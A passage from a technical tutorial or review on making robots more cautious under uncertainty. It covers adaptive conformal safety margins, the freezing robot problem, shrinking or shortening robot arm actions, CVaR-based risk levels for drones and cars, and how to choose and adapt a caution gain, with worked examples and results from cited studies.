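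One miss lowers the working rate from 5% to 0.25%, so the margin grows to the largest of the 30 errors. A second miss in a row would push the rate below zero, and in the original theory the margin then becomes infinite. Dixit and colleagues cap it at the largest physically possible error, but even that can be too wide for a corridor, because a person walking at 1.4 m/s who suddenly turns sideways can be 0.7 metres off her predicted line after half a second.

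The robot also can't check a prediction for half a second ahead until that half second has passed, so it keeps a separate record of errors and a separate margin for each length of time it predicts ahead. The mathematical guarantee covers only predictions one step ahead, and only their average over time. With the numbers above, the average chance that the margin is large enough is at least 93% over 100 updates and approaches 95% over longer runs. Because this is an average, all the cases where the margin is too small could still occur during one encounter with an erratic person.

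Dixit and colleagues tested adaptive margins on a simulated drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 simulations for each target rate. The alternatives they tested included a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that here assumes bell-shaped errors. At a target rate of 5%, the planner found a solution in 80.9% of cases with adaptive margins and 97.6% with the Kalman filter. Whenever it found one, the drone avoided the frisbee with either method, but its average closest distance to the frisbee was 36% smaller with adaptive margins.

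The adaptive margins reduced unnecessary detours but left the drone without a valid plan in almost a fifth of cases. Dixit and colleagues trace this to sudden jumps in the margin when γ is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller. Their safety guarantee doesn't apply to these cases, because it assumes the planner always finds a solution.

Two later methods address parts of this problem. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) replaces circular margins with ellipses and updates their shape from recent errors. If the person in the corridor walks straight but at varying speed, her position might have a standard deviation of 0.35 metres along the corridor and 0.1 metres across it. A circle that covers the larger error would block the way past her on both sides, whereas an ellipse would take up only 0.2 metres on each side.

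*CoCoNav* (2026) generates candidate paths first and then uses the margins to certify their safety, instead of building the margins into the planner as hard constraints. When a prediction's error becomes known late, it checks the error against the margin that was in force when the robot made the prediction. Because paths are generated separately, the planner may not have to search for a solution that satisfies every margin at once, but it still can't produce a safe path where the margins leave no room for one.

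Fisac and colleagues' method and these error-based margins both respond only after someone has moved unexpectedly. Neither helps the robot avoid a glass wall it hasn't detected, because there is no predicted object to put a margin around.

### Penalizing uncertain headings

The planner of Lütjens and colleagues can respond earlier, because it scores the directions in which the robot could move instead of the obstacles. At each step it considers 11 headings between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. Five networks each predict the probability of a collision 20 times per heading with different units switched off. With the weights that Lütjens and colleagues used, the cost function introduced earlier becomes

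cost = 200 × Var(p) + 25 × E(p) + 2 × t

In the formula, each second to the goal adds 2 points, and the average predicted collision probability adds between 0 and 25. Disagreement between the predictions adds more. A standard deviation of 0.1 adds 2 points, as much as one extra second of travel or an 8-percentage-point rise in the collision probability. A standard deviation of 0.3 adds 18 points, as much as 9 extra seconds. The formula contains no margin in metres. The robot keeps more distance from an unfamiliar obstacle when the networks disagree more about headings close to it than about headings into open space. This happened when Lütjens and colleagues added noise to an obstacle's measured position, and the robot swung around the obstacle.

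If the variance penalty applied from the start of training, the robot would avoid uncertain situations and collect little data about them. Lütjens and colleagues therefore start the penalty's weight at a large negative value, which rewards uncertain headings, and gradually raise it to 200. This only makes sense where collisions are harmless, as in their simulation.

If the person in the corridor is so unpredictable that every heading is equally uncertain, the penalty no longer affects the trained robot's choice, and the robot keeps going. It can't slow down or stop, because its 11 options differ only in direction. Lütjens and colleagues left speed out of the penalty because slowing isn't always safe, but a robot in a corridor needs at least the option to stop. In the same situation, a planner with a hard constraint would reject every path and, unless it had another plan, stand still.

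### When the margins leave no path

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) addresses the freezing robot problem, in which a robot stands still because every path looks unsafe. The corridor with σ = 0.35 metres is a small example. The robot stops because the margins overlap both walls, but it could probably get past the person, who would have to stray far from her predicted line to touch it.

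Predictions get worse further into the future, so planning farther ahead makes freezing more likely. Suppose the person's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. Her sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres after 1 second and 0.3 metres after 1.5 seconds. With z = 2, every plan to pass her more than 1.5 seconds from now fails. If the robot drives at 1.5 m/s and she walks at 1.4 m/s, it finds no path while they are more than about 4.4 metres apart. A path may open up as they get closer, so the robot shouldn't stop just because it hasn't found one yet. It can continue as long as it can still stop before reaching her, allowing for her movement. For the same reason, it makes sense that Hewing and colleagues tighten only the early part of the plan.

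The effect is much stronger in a real crowd. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a faster version of Fisac and colleagues' approach on a real robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room with up to five people. The robot was too cautious around several people because their predicted positions covered most of the free space. The predictions extended 3 seconds ahead, and in that time someone walking at 1.42 m/s can reach any point within 4.3 metres, a circle with a larger area than the room.

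Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming that anyone the camera detected as stationary would not move fast. This frees a lot of space, but it makes the robot less prepared for a person who suddenly sets off. In one version of the system, the robot also kept following its previous path when it couldn't find a collision-free one. This keeps the robot from freezing, but the path is based on outdated predictions. The researchers saw some near-misses with people, which they attribute to tracking errors and differences between the model and real behaviour.

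Faster computation is a safer way to gain room. Lu and colleagues calculate that a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it get 0.24 metres closer during a delay of 0.1 seconds. By using a graphics processor, they cut the time needed to predict one person's movements ten steps ahead from about 2.5 seconds to 0.008 seconds. The slower time comes from unoptimized code on an ordinary processor, so the gain over a well-written program would be smaller.

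However, even perfect predictions of where people would walk if the robot weren't there can leave it stuck. Three people walking side by side and evenly spaced in the 3-metre corridor leave four gaps of 0.3 metres, and the robot needs 0.6. A human would keep walking and expect the others to move over. Trautman and Krause have the robot predict that people will make way for it too, instead of treating their paths as fixed.

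In the example with one person, suppose the robot predicts she will move 0.3 metres to one side as it approaches. That leaves 0.9 metres of clearance on the other side, enough for the 0.7-metre margin. The path the robot had rejected is now acceptable, although neither z nor σ has changed.

But she may not move, perhaps because she is looking at her phone or expects the robot to go around her. A robot that planned to pass 0.7 metres from her predicted position would then pass only 0.4 metres from her actual one. The three people side by side are a greater problem, because if they don't move over, there is no gap and the robot has to stop in front of them.

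Lu and colleagues make this criticism of Trautman and Krause's approach, which they class with methods that assume people always cooperate to avoid collisions. But they noticed that people in their own tests often adjusted their movements to the robot. Ignoring cooperation is therefore also inaccurate, though it is safer than assuming people always cooperate. Fisac and colleagues deliberately assume that the person won't react. If the person does make way, the robot has more room than it planned for.

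A robot could avoid committing to either assumption by watching for early signs of cooperation. Suppose it starts with an 80% belief that the person will make way. By the time she is 4 metres away, 90% of people who are going to make way have begun to move aside, while 10% of the others have drifted the same way by chance. If she hasn't moved, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 31%

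The robot can then slow down and stop at the side of the corridor while there is still room. These percentages are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones, preferably in the building where the robot will work. This direct check seems necessary because Lütjens and colleagues' uncertainty estimate gave no clear warning of uncooperative pedestrians.

The robot can also make her intentions easier to read by moving to its own side early and seeing whether she moves to hers. This resembles dual control, in which a robot chooses some of its actions to reduce its uncertainty. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, allow such actions only if the robot can first verify that they are safe and within a fixed budget. They applied this to air resistance and tyre grip, which don't change when tested, but an early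 move to the side may itself persuade her to make way.

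## Taking smaller, shorter or more risk-averse actions

An uncertain robot arm can move less per command, look again sooner or press more gently. If it can predict how well each action will turn out, it can also choose one whose worst outcomes are mild. These options are useful because an arm can't keep its distance from a cup it has to pick up, and slowing down can be difficult. Many arm policies output a series of position changes instead of a speed, and they may work badly at speeds missing from their training data.

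### Shrinking the movement

The simplest rule multiplies every commanded movement by a factor that falls as uncertainty rises, such as

factor = 1 / (1 + k × u)

where u is the uncertainty score and k the caution gain. Suppose the policy outputs an action chunk of eight position changes of 1 cm each, and the factor is 0.5. The arm moves 4 cm instead of 8 before the policy plans again, so a wrong chunk takes it only half as far in the wrong direction.

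Shrinking a path is different from following it slowly. Suppose the arm has to lift a block out of a tray whose 3 cm rim is 1 cm to the side of the block. The chunk moves the block up 4 cm in four steps, then sideways 4 cm in four more. If the robot halves every step, the block rises only 2 cm before it moves sideways, and it hits the rim. If the robot instead splits each step into two half-steps, the first eight raise the block the full 4 cm and the next eight carry it over the rim. The two methods are equivalent only if the path is straight or the policy replans after every step.

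Smaller steps can also produce too little force to move an object. Many arms behave like a spring, pushing with a force equal to their stiffness times the distance between the commanded and actual positions. At a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a 1 cm step into a box pushes with 5 newtons and a half-step with 2.5. If the box needs 4 newtons to start sliding, the half-step doesn't move it. A controller that adds each step to the previous command reaches 5 newtons on the second half-step and moves the box, but one that adds each step to the measured position keeps pushing with only 2.5 newtons.

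The rule should not apply to the gripper. If the fingers are 8 cm apart and have to close by 5 cm to hold a 3 cm cube, halving the command leaves them 5.5 cm apart and the cube stays on the table.

### Why small steps can confuse the policy

*FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a policy runs at a speed it wasn't trained for. Its method speeds up or slows down an existing policy at a person's request, not in response to uncertainty, but it changes the length of the steps in much the same way. When a person requests half speed, the method sends twice as many movement commands and multiplies each by a factor f. With f = 0.5, the arm follows the original path at half speed.

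FreeSpeed uses that factor only when the path is straight. It measures how sharply the direction changes between adjacent movements within a chunk:

inconsistency = 1 − cos(angle between the two movements)

It takes the largest value in the chunk and sets

f = f_c + (f_s − f_c) × e^(−50 × inconsistency)

where f_s is the requested speed and f_c is a fixed limit closer to 1. A turn of about 10 degrees moves f halfway from f_s to f_c, and a turn of 20 degrees moves it 95% of the way. The arm therefore takes nearly normal steps wherever its path is jagged. Gripper commands stay unscaled.

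Jagged paths tend to occur at delicate moments. In the demonstrations that Hu and colleagues examined, inconsistency peaked when the arm grasped or placed an object. They attribute this partly to the human operators hesitating. The policy then learns to reproduce the small turns that result.

Tests of the method used a real robot arm and four tasks, including stacking cubes and pouring almonds, with 20 runs per task at each setting. At normal speed, the policy succeeded in 93.8% of runs.

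| Requested speed | Success with plain slowdown | Actual speed | Success with FreeSpeed | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 82.5% | 0.57× | 96.2% | 0.68× |
| 0.3× | 66.2% | 0.37× | 93.8% | 0.47× |
| 0.2× | 55.0% | 0.25× | 90.0% | 0.40× |

FreeSpeed slows the arm less than requested, but it had a higher success rate than plain slowdown even when the arm's actual speed was almost the same. At that speed, which took a request of 0.2× with FreeSpeed and 0.3× with plain slowdown, the arm succeeded in 90.0% of runs with FreeSpeed and 66.2% with plain slowdown. Where the arm slows down therefore seems to matter more than how much it slows down.

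According to Hu and colleagues, this happens because a policy relies on observations like those in its demonstrations. When the arm takes smaller steps, successive observations are closer together than in training, so the policy receives unfamiliar inputs, predicts worse movements and drifts further from its training data. In one simulated task, they measured the distance from observations to the nearest training examples. At double speed, the typical distance was 1.68 times its normal-speed value with plain rescaling and 1.09 times with FreeSpeed. They found the same pattern when the arm slowed down.

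A robot that shrinks its steps when it is uncertain risks entering a feedback loop in which smaller steps make its observations less familiar, raising the uncertainty score and shrinking the steps further. If the score also rises during grasping and placing, the robot will shrink its steps most in those phases, where FreeSpeed shrinks them least.

The danger varies by task. In simulation, plain slowdown to 0.3× cut success at putting a bowl in a tray from 100% to 60%, but raised success at putting a mug on a plate from 64% to 74%. All these tests took place in conditions like those in training. In an unfamiliar scene, small steps may be worth a lower success rate if they make the failures milder. A developer should first run the policy with smaller steps in familiar scenes, to measure how much the smaller steps alone reduce success. If the drop is large, training on demonstrations recorded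 or replayed at lower speeds may help, because it would make slow movement familiar to the policy.

### Planning again sooner

A robot can keep its movements at full size but execute fewer of them before it looks again. At 30 commands per second, an arm that executes 50 commands from one chunk moves for 1.7 seconds without using a new camera image. If it executes only 10, it replans after a third of a second.

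Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, choose this number separately for each chunk. Their method, DUAC, works with flow-matching policies. When the policy has made 90% of the small shifts that form a chunk, DUAC estimates how much each action could still vary:

uncertainty of action i = (1 − s)² / s × (D + (1 − s) × Tᵢ)

Here s is the progress (0.9), D is the number of values in one action, and Tᵢ measures how the next shift reacts to small changes in action i. If the shift pushes a changed action back to where it was heading, Tᵢ is negative and the uncertainty is low. With D = 7, the uncertainty is 0.078 at Tᵢ = 0 and 0.011 at Tᵢ = −60.

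DUAC then averages the scores of the first action, the first two, the first three and so on. The robot stops before the action that raises this running average most. For example, suppose eight actions have scores of 1, 1, 1, 1.2, 3, 3.5, 4 and 4. The running average rises from 1.05 to 1.44 at the fifth action, its largest jump, so the robot executes four actions and plans again. A minimum number of actions per plan keeps it from replanning too often.

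Multiplying all eight scores by ten wouldn't change this result. The rule finds the point where a chunk becomes less reliable than its beginning, but it doesn't respond to a chunk that is unreliable from the start. A developer who wants the robot to look more often when its overall uncertainty is high has to add a separate rule.

Ben-Ami and colleagues tested DUAC only in simulation. In one test they moved objects away from their usual positions by increasing amounts.

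| Size of the shift | Success with 10 actions per chunk | Success with DUAC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| 0.2 | 54.7% | 57.8% |
| 0.3 | 34.0% | 37.1% |
| 0.4 | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Overall | 47.2% | 49.2% |

The gains are small, and chance may account for some of them. DUAC also replanned more often, making 27.8 decisions per run instead of 22.2. The comparison doesn't include a robot that always executes about eight actions, so part of the gain may come from replanning more often everywhere. A second test, on 24 kitchen tasks, included two fixed settings. Success was 51.8% with 25 actions per chunk, 49.8% with 50, and 52.3% with DUAC, which executed about 30 on average. DUAC beat the better fixed setting by only half a percentage point, though it needed 15% fewer decisions.

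The uncertainty score rose steadily as the objects moved further, so a lack of warning didn't cause the policy's failures at the largest shift. Looking again helps when the arm has drifted off course or an object has slipped, because the new image shows the error. It helps much less when the policy hasn't learned to reach an object in that position, because the same policy generates the next chunk of actions.

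Replanning also has drawbacks. Generating a chunk took 204 milliseconds with DUAC and 68 without it. An older method, which generates 20 chunks and shortens the horizon where they differ, took 583 milliseconds. That method also shortens the horizon when the differences are harmless. When the task was to put two coffee pots on a stove, the sampled chunks could start with either pot, so the older method replanned 58 times per run and DUAC 49 times. Both succeeded in 75% of runs. Unnecessary replanning can make the arm hesitate between the pots if each new plan might choose the other one.

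### Pressing more gently and limiting corrections

A robot arm that behaves like a spring can respond to uncertainty by lowering its stiffness. *Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives* (Silvério et al., 2019) does this where human demonstrations are sparse. Suppose the arm tries to move to a point 4 cm behind a cupboard wall that it hasn't detected. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, it presses on the wall with 20 newtons of force. With a stiffness of 100, it presses with 4.

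The softer arm still hits the wall, but less hard. It is also less precise, because an unexpected half-kilogram load pulls it down by about 5 cm, compared with about 1 cm at the higher stiffness. If the arm is carrying a full cup of coffee, that drop could be worse than a firm bump.

Another option is to limit how far the robot departs from a policy that already works reasonably well. In residual learning, the robot adds a learned correction to the action of such a base policy:

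action = base action + correction

If the correction to the base policy's action is unreliable, the robot can shrink the correction and keep the base action at full size. The arm then does what the base policy would have done, which avoids the problems of half-sized pushes and half-closed grippers. The resulting action is only as safe as the base policy in that situation.

Dodeja and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, use the base policy's uncertainty to decide where the robot should try corrections during training. The robot explores mainly where the base policy is unsure, because there is less to gain where it is already confident. Greater uncertainty therefore allows larger departures from the base policy, which is the opposite of caution. That suits training where mistakes do little harm, but a developer shouldn't apply the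 same rule to a robot working near people.

### Judging actions by their worst outcomes

Some policies predict the return of each action, which is the total reward the robot can expect to collect after taking it. A distributional policy predicts a whole range of possible returns instead of one average. The robot can then rank its actions by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, write it as

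CVaR at level α = (1/α) × ∫ Z(u) du, from u = 0 to α

where Z(u) is the return that the action falls below with probability u. At α = 0.1, this is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. At α = 1, it is the ordinary average, and the robot is risk-neutral.

Suppose a drone can fly through a narrow gap or take a detour. Flying through the gap has a 90% chance of a return of 40 and a 10% chance of a crash, which gives a return of −25. The detour always gives a return of 30.

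| Risk level α | Value of the gap | Value of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5 | 30 | Gap |
| 0.5 | 27 | 30 | Detour |
| 0.25 | 14 | 30 | Detour |
| 0.1 | −25 | 30 | Detour |

The drone switches to the detour once α falls below 0.65.

Ranking actions by CVaR makes the robot gradually more cautious as uncertainty rises, even with a fixed α. If returns follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, CVaR equals the mean minus 0.80σ at α = 0.5 and the mean minus 1.75σ at α = 0.1. A fixed α therefore already sets a caution gain, the multiplier on σ. Lowering α when uncertainty rises increases this multiplier too, so the robot counts the same uncertainty twice.

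### Changing the risk level during a run

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, let a drone weighing 27.5 grams adjust its own risk level. The drone detects obstacles with only four laser beams, so it misses anything between them. Its measure of uncertainty, U, is how widely the worse half of the predicted returns spreads out below the median. With the settings they used, their step-by-step update rule works out to

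α = 0.1 + 0.9 × sigmoid(c − (U − U₀))

where U₀ is the uncertainty at the start of the flight and c depends on the starting risk level. If c is 3, the drone starts at α = 0.96. It falls to 0.55 when U has risen by 3 and to 0.14 when U has risen by 6. Because only the change since take-off counts, a drone that starts in the middle of clutter treats that level of uncertainty as normal. A developer could avoid this by replacing U₀ with a fixed reference value.

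Liu and colleagues compared this drone with others that kept a fixed risk level, using 100 random simulated maps with 12 obstacles. The results are below. The share of flights that ran out of time is calculated from the other two shares.

| Risk level | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.1 s |
| Always 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.5 s |
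| Always 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.2 s |
| Always 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.5 s |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.8 s |

The adaptive drone collided far less often than the risk-neutral one. It collided about as often as the drone that was always very cautious, but reached the goal more often and in 36% less time. The pattern was similar with six obstacles, where the collision rates were 30% for the risk-neutral drone, 15% for the most cautious one and 17% for the adaptive one. In 15 flights with a real drone, the risk-neutral version crashed five times, while the adaptive and most cautious versions didn't hit anything. The adaptive drone was again faster than the cautious one.

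This supports adapting the risk level to save time, but a later test casts doubt on the result. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DRL-ORA*, trained the same method on the same simulated task and ran each policy 500 times. With 12 obstacles, the adaptive and risk-neutral drones both collided in 25% of flights. With two obstacles, the adaptive drone collided in 9% of flights and the risk-neutral drone in 4%. They suggest that the adaptive method struggles in dense clutter because it has no memory and reacts only to the current observation. The method had the same limitation in the original test, so this doesn't explain why the results differ. The benefit probably depends heavily on how training turns out.

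Wu and colleagues instead measure epistemic uncertainty through disagreement within an ensemble, and choose the risk level that would have kept the estimated risk steadiest so far. With 12 obstacles, their drone reached the goal in 64% of flights, compared with 52% for the risk-neutral drone. But it collided in 28% of flights, slightly more than the risk-neutral drone's 25%. The gain came from a drop, from 23% to 8%, in flights that ended without reaching the goal or hitting anything.

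The choice of signal may be part of the difficulty. The spread that Liu and colleagues use reflects chance and what the drone's sensors can't detect, but not a lack of training data. All their drones, including the adaptive one, got stuck in a U-shaped obstacle, which Liu and colleagues think was rare in training. *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses unfamiliar situations by setting α from a novelty score. The score is the error one network makes when imitating a second, random network, and it is large on inputs unlike those the first network was trained on. As with other novelty scores, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the robot is in danger.

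Zhang and colleagues object to any rule that converts a single signal into a risk level. A boat's sensors can give identical readings in two stretches of water when only one has a strong current, so no rule based on those readings can make the boat more careful only where the current is strong. Their robot instead considers many ways of weighting good and bad outcomes, and picks the action that does best under the least favourable weighting. This removes the need to choose α at each moment, but a developer still has to decide which weightings to include, and a wide set makes the robot cautious everywhere.

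### Adding disagreement to the worst case

CVaR can account for missing data if an ensemble predicts the returns. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trains several networks, each of which predicts a range of returns, and pools their predictions before averaging the worst outcomes. Suppose four of five networks predict a return of 10 with certainty, and the fifth predicts a 50% chance of a return of 10 and a 50% chance of a rollover, with a return of 0. In the pooled prediction, a rollover has a 10% chance, so the average return is still 9, but the average of the worst 10% is 0. If the robot instead computed CVaR separately for each network and then averaged the results, it would get 8, and the fifth network's prediction would have little influence.

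(A developer comparing these methods should check how each defines its risk level. Stachowicz and Levine count in the other direction, so their level of 0.9 refers to the worst 10% of outcomes.)

They used this on an off-road car that learns by driving. The car starts with a low limit on the speed it may command, and the limit rises only as far as the pooled worst-case return improves. This relies on slow driving being safe to begin with. The table gives the average number of rollovers during simulated training, over five runs per version.

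| Version | Flat ground | Bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning method | 287 | 363 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 |
| RACER without the rising limit | 108 | 152 |
| Full RACER | 69 | 100 |

Most of the reduction in rollovers came from the parts of the method that don't depend on epistemic uncertainty, but adding epistemic uncertainty still cut the remaining rollovers by about 40%. The car also ended up faster on flat ground, at 6.8 m/s compared with 5.9 m/s for the standard method. Stachowicz and Levine think the standard method was slower because frequent crashes make returns harder to learn. A real model car had two failures during training instead of four, and none above 2 m/s instead of two, but these numbers are too small to show much.

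These results concern crashes during training. The ensemble affects the car only by shaping its policy in training, and afterwards the policy network controls the car without it. The ensemble's disagreement therefore wouldn't change the car's behaviour on unfamiliar ground unless the car kept learning. Kahn and colleagues' planner instead uses its ensemble before every movement, which takes more computation but lets the robot respond to a new situation the first time it meets one.

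## Deciding how strongly caution should respond

A robot with too low a caution gain is almost as reckless as it would be without one, while too high a gain makes it move very slowly through familiar places. A developer can find a reasonable value in between by putting the score on a meaningful scale, choosing the shape of the response, measuring the effect of several gains, and smoothing the result, in that order.

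Suppose the delivery robot's uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the logits from five collision predictors. The robot always computes this score for the same reference movement, 1.5 seconds straight ahead at 1.5 m/s. If it used its current movement instead, slowing down would shorten the path and probably lower the score. The robot would then speed up, which would raise the score again.

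### Putting the score on a familiar scale

A raw score of 1.3 means little until the developer knows which scores are normal. The developer therefore drives the robot through familiar corridors, using recordings that the networks didn't train on, and finds that the median score is 0.5 and that 5% of moments score above 0.9. The normalised score is

n = (raw score − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5)

A typical moment has n = 0, and only 5% of familiar moments exceed n = 1. In the glass corridor, the raw score of 1.3 becomes n = 2. Percentiles would be a poor substitute because every score above the highest familiar one would count as 100%, so the robot would be equally cautious for all of them.

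How often a threshold triggers caution depends on the spread of the uncertainty scores as well as their typical value. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) describes an agent that pauses when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold and waits for a plan from a small language model. Its average uncertainty on familiar observations was about 0.09, just below the threshold of 0.1. If those scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, 31% of them would exceed the threshold.

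The spread also has to describe variation between single moments. Lütjens and colleagues report an average uncertainty of 0.363 in familiar conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.033, and 0.820 when they added sensor noise. They averaged over 50 episodes per session, and the standard deviation seems to describe differences between sessions. Scores from individual moments probably vary far more, so the gap of almost 14 standard deviations between the two conditions probably overstates how clearly a single score would reveal the noise.

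### Choosing the shape and the end points

The robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s, and suppose its minimum is 0.3 m/s. With a caution gain k, three simple responses are

straight line: v = 1.5 × (1 − k × n)

flat, then falling: v = 1.5 × (1 − k × (n − 1)) once n exceeds 1

smooth curve: v = 0.3 + 1.2 × e^(−k × n)

The first two never go below 0.3 m/s, and all three give 1.5 m/s when n is negative. With k = 0.4, the speeds in m/s are as follows.

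| Normalised score n | Straight line | Flat, then falling | Smooth curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

The straight line slows the robot at half of all familiar moments, since half of them have n above 0. The smooth curve has the same problem, and it is steepest near n = 0, where changes in the score are mostly noise. The flat response keeps the robot at full speed for 95% of familiar moments, so it seems the best default. A score like Lao Beyer and Karaman's is an exception. It is informative only when it is very low, so the flat part of the response should be at the low speed instead.

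Slowing to a minimum speed is enough near walls, but near a stairwell the robot has to be able to stop completely. A stopped robot usually keeps getting the same sensor readings, so its uncertainty score may never fall and it may never start again. It therefore needs another way to get moving again, such as calling a remote operator after 10 seconds.

### Picking the gain

The developer then runs the robot with several gains and compares failures with task performance. The times below follow from the flat response in a 40-metre corridor with 5 metres of unfamiliar floor, where n = 2, but the crash counts are invented.

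| Setting | Time | Crashes in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 26.7 s | 40 |
| k = 0.2 | 27.5 s | 26 |
| k = 0.4 | 28.9 s | 15 |
| k = 0.6 | 31.7 s | 12 |
| k = 0.8 | 40.0 s | 11 |
| Constant 1.38 m/s | 28.9 s | 35 |

A gain of 0.4 looks like a good choice. Raising it to 0.6 adds almost 3 seconds, and the drop from 15 crashes to 12 could easily be due to chance. The constant-caution baseline in the last row takes as long as k = 0.4 but has more than twice as many crashes, so the uncertainty score is useful in this example.

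If a higher gain mainly makes crashes slower, a crash count won't show most of its effect. Kahn and colleagues therefore plot the number of crashes at or above each speed, alongside how well the robot did its task.

If the developer has a maximum acceptable crash rate, there is a formal way to choose. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give a rule that takes the boldest setting whose average loss in N test runs satisfies

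average loss ≤ ε − (1 − ε) / N

where ε is the acceptable rate and each crash counts as a loss of 1. With ε = 5% and 500 runs, the limit is 4.8%, or 24 crashes. The rule rejects k = 0.2 and accepts k = 0.4. The probability of a crash on the next run is then at most 5%, averaged over the possible sets of test runs. With fewer than 19 test runs, no setting passes, even without a single crash.

This guarantee assumes that the next run comes from the same mix of conditions as the test runs, and that more caution never makes a run worse. The second assumption can fail. When Hu and colleagues slowed a robot arm by shrinking its steps, its success rate fell with each reduction in speed.

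Developers also can't use recordings made at one gain to tell what would have happened at another, because a slower robot sees different things and meets different people. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes this point about tuning parameters that limit how boldly a policy acts. The value of such a parameter doesn't correspond to a failure rate, so a developer has to measure the risk by running the system at each value.

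A gain that works for one task may not work for another. Hu and colleagues set a simulated arm to work at double speed and multiplied all its steps by a constant factor. The factor with the best combination of speed and success was 1.3, 1.8 or 1.4, depending on the task. That test was about speeding up, but it suggests developers should recheck the gain for each new task.

### Smoothing the response

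A reflection can raise the score for a single image. Without smoothing, the robot would brake and then accelerate again. One filter takes the median of the last three scores, which ignores a spike in one image and delays a real rise by only one image. The robot can also limit how fast its speed changes, say to 0.5 m/s² when slowing down and 0.2 m/s² when speeding up, except when it brakes for a detected obstacle.

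Suppose the camera takes 10 images per second, the score has been steady at 0.7, and a reflection appears in image 2. The robot sees the glass corridor from image 5 onwards.

| Image | Raw score | n | Speed requested without smoothing | Speed requested with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.50 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| 2 | 1.7 | 3 | 0.30 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.50 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
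| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.50 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.90 m/s | 1.50 m/s |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.90 m/s | 1.45 m/s |
| 7 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.90 m/s | 1.40 m/s |

The drawback is that the robot needs more distance to slow down. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.9 m/s at this rate takes 1.44 metres, and the robot covers another 0.15 metres during the filter's delay. If the score rises when the robot is only half a metre from the glass corridor, it will have slowed only to about 1.4 m/s when it enters. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison of gains with the smoothing switched on.

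### Adjusting the gain from experience

A gain chosen in one building may be wrong in the next. Lekeufack and colleagues propose adjusting the behaviour while the robot works, using the losses it observes:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ε − lossₜ)

Here λ sets how bold the robot is, η is a learning rate and ε is the acceptable average loss. (In their navigation experiment, a larger λ makes the robot more careful instead, so a developer should check the sign.) Written for the caution gain, the rule is

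new gain = old gain + η × (loss − ε)

This resembles the rule that Dixit and colleagues use for safety margins, but it responds to the robot's losses rather than to its prediction errors. Mispredicting a pedestrian on the far side of a square doesn't affect the gain unless it leads to a loss.

Suppose the delivery robot updates its gain every 10 seconds. The loss is 1 if it passed within 20 centimetres of something in that time and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a close pass raises the gain by 0.095 and a period without one lowers it by 0.005.

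| Period | Close pass? | Gain afterwards | Speed at n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.400 | 0.90 m/s |
| 1 | No | 0.395 | 0.91 m/s |
| 2 | No | 0.390 | 0.92 m/s |
| 3 | Yes | 0.485 | 0.77 m/s |
| 4 | Yes | 0.580 | 0.63 m/s |
| 5 | No | 0.575 | 0.64 m/s |

Lekeufack and colleagues prove a limit on the average loss after t periods. For the caution gain, it is

average loss ≤ ε + ((safe gain − starting gain) / η + K) / t

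A gain is safe if keeping the robot's gain at or above that level for K periods brings the average loss down to ε or less. Suppose the safe gain is 0.8 and K = 1. The limit on the average loss after t periods is then 5% + 5/t, which is 10% after 100 periods and 5.5% after 1,000 periods (almost three hours). The proof does not depend on how people behave or how good the predictions are.

However, the limit applies to the average over the robot's past, not to the next second. After 10 periods the limit is 55%, which allows five close passes, possibly all in a row. The gain also falls during clear periods. After 80 of them, or about 13 minutes, it would drop from 0.4 to zero, and the robot could enter an unfamiliar corridor with no caution. A developer can prevent this by never letting the gain fall below the value chosen in testing. The limit still holds because this change only adds caution.

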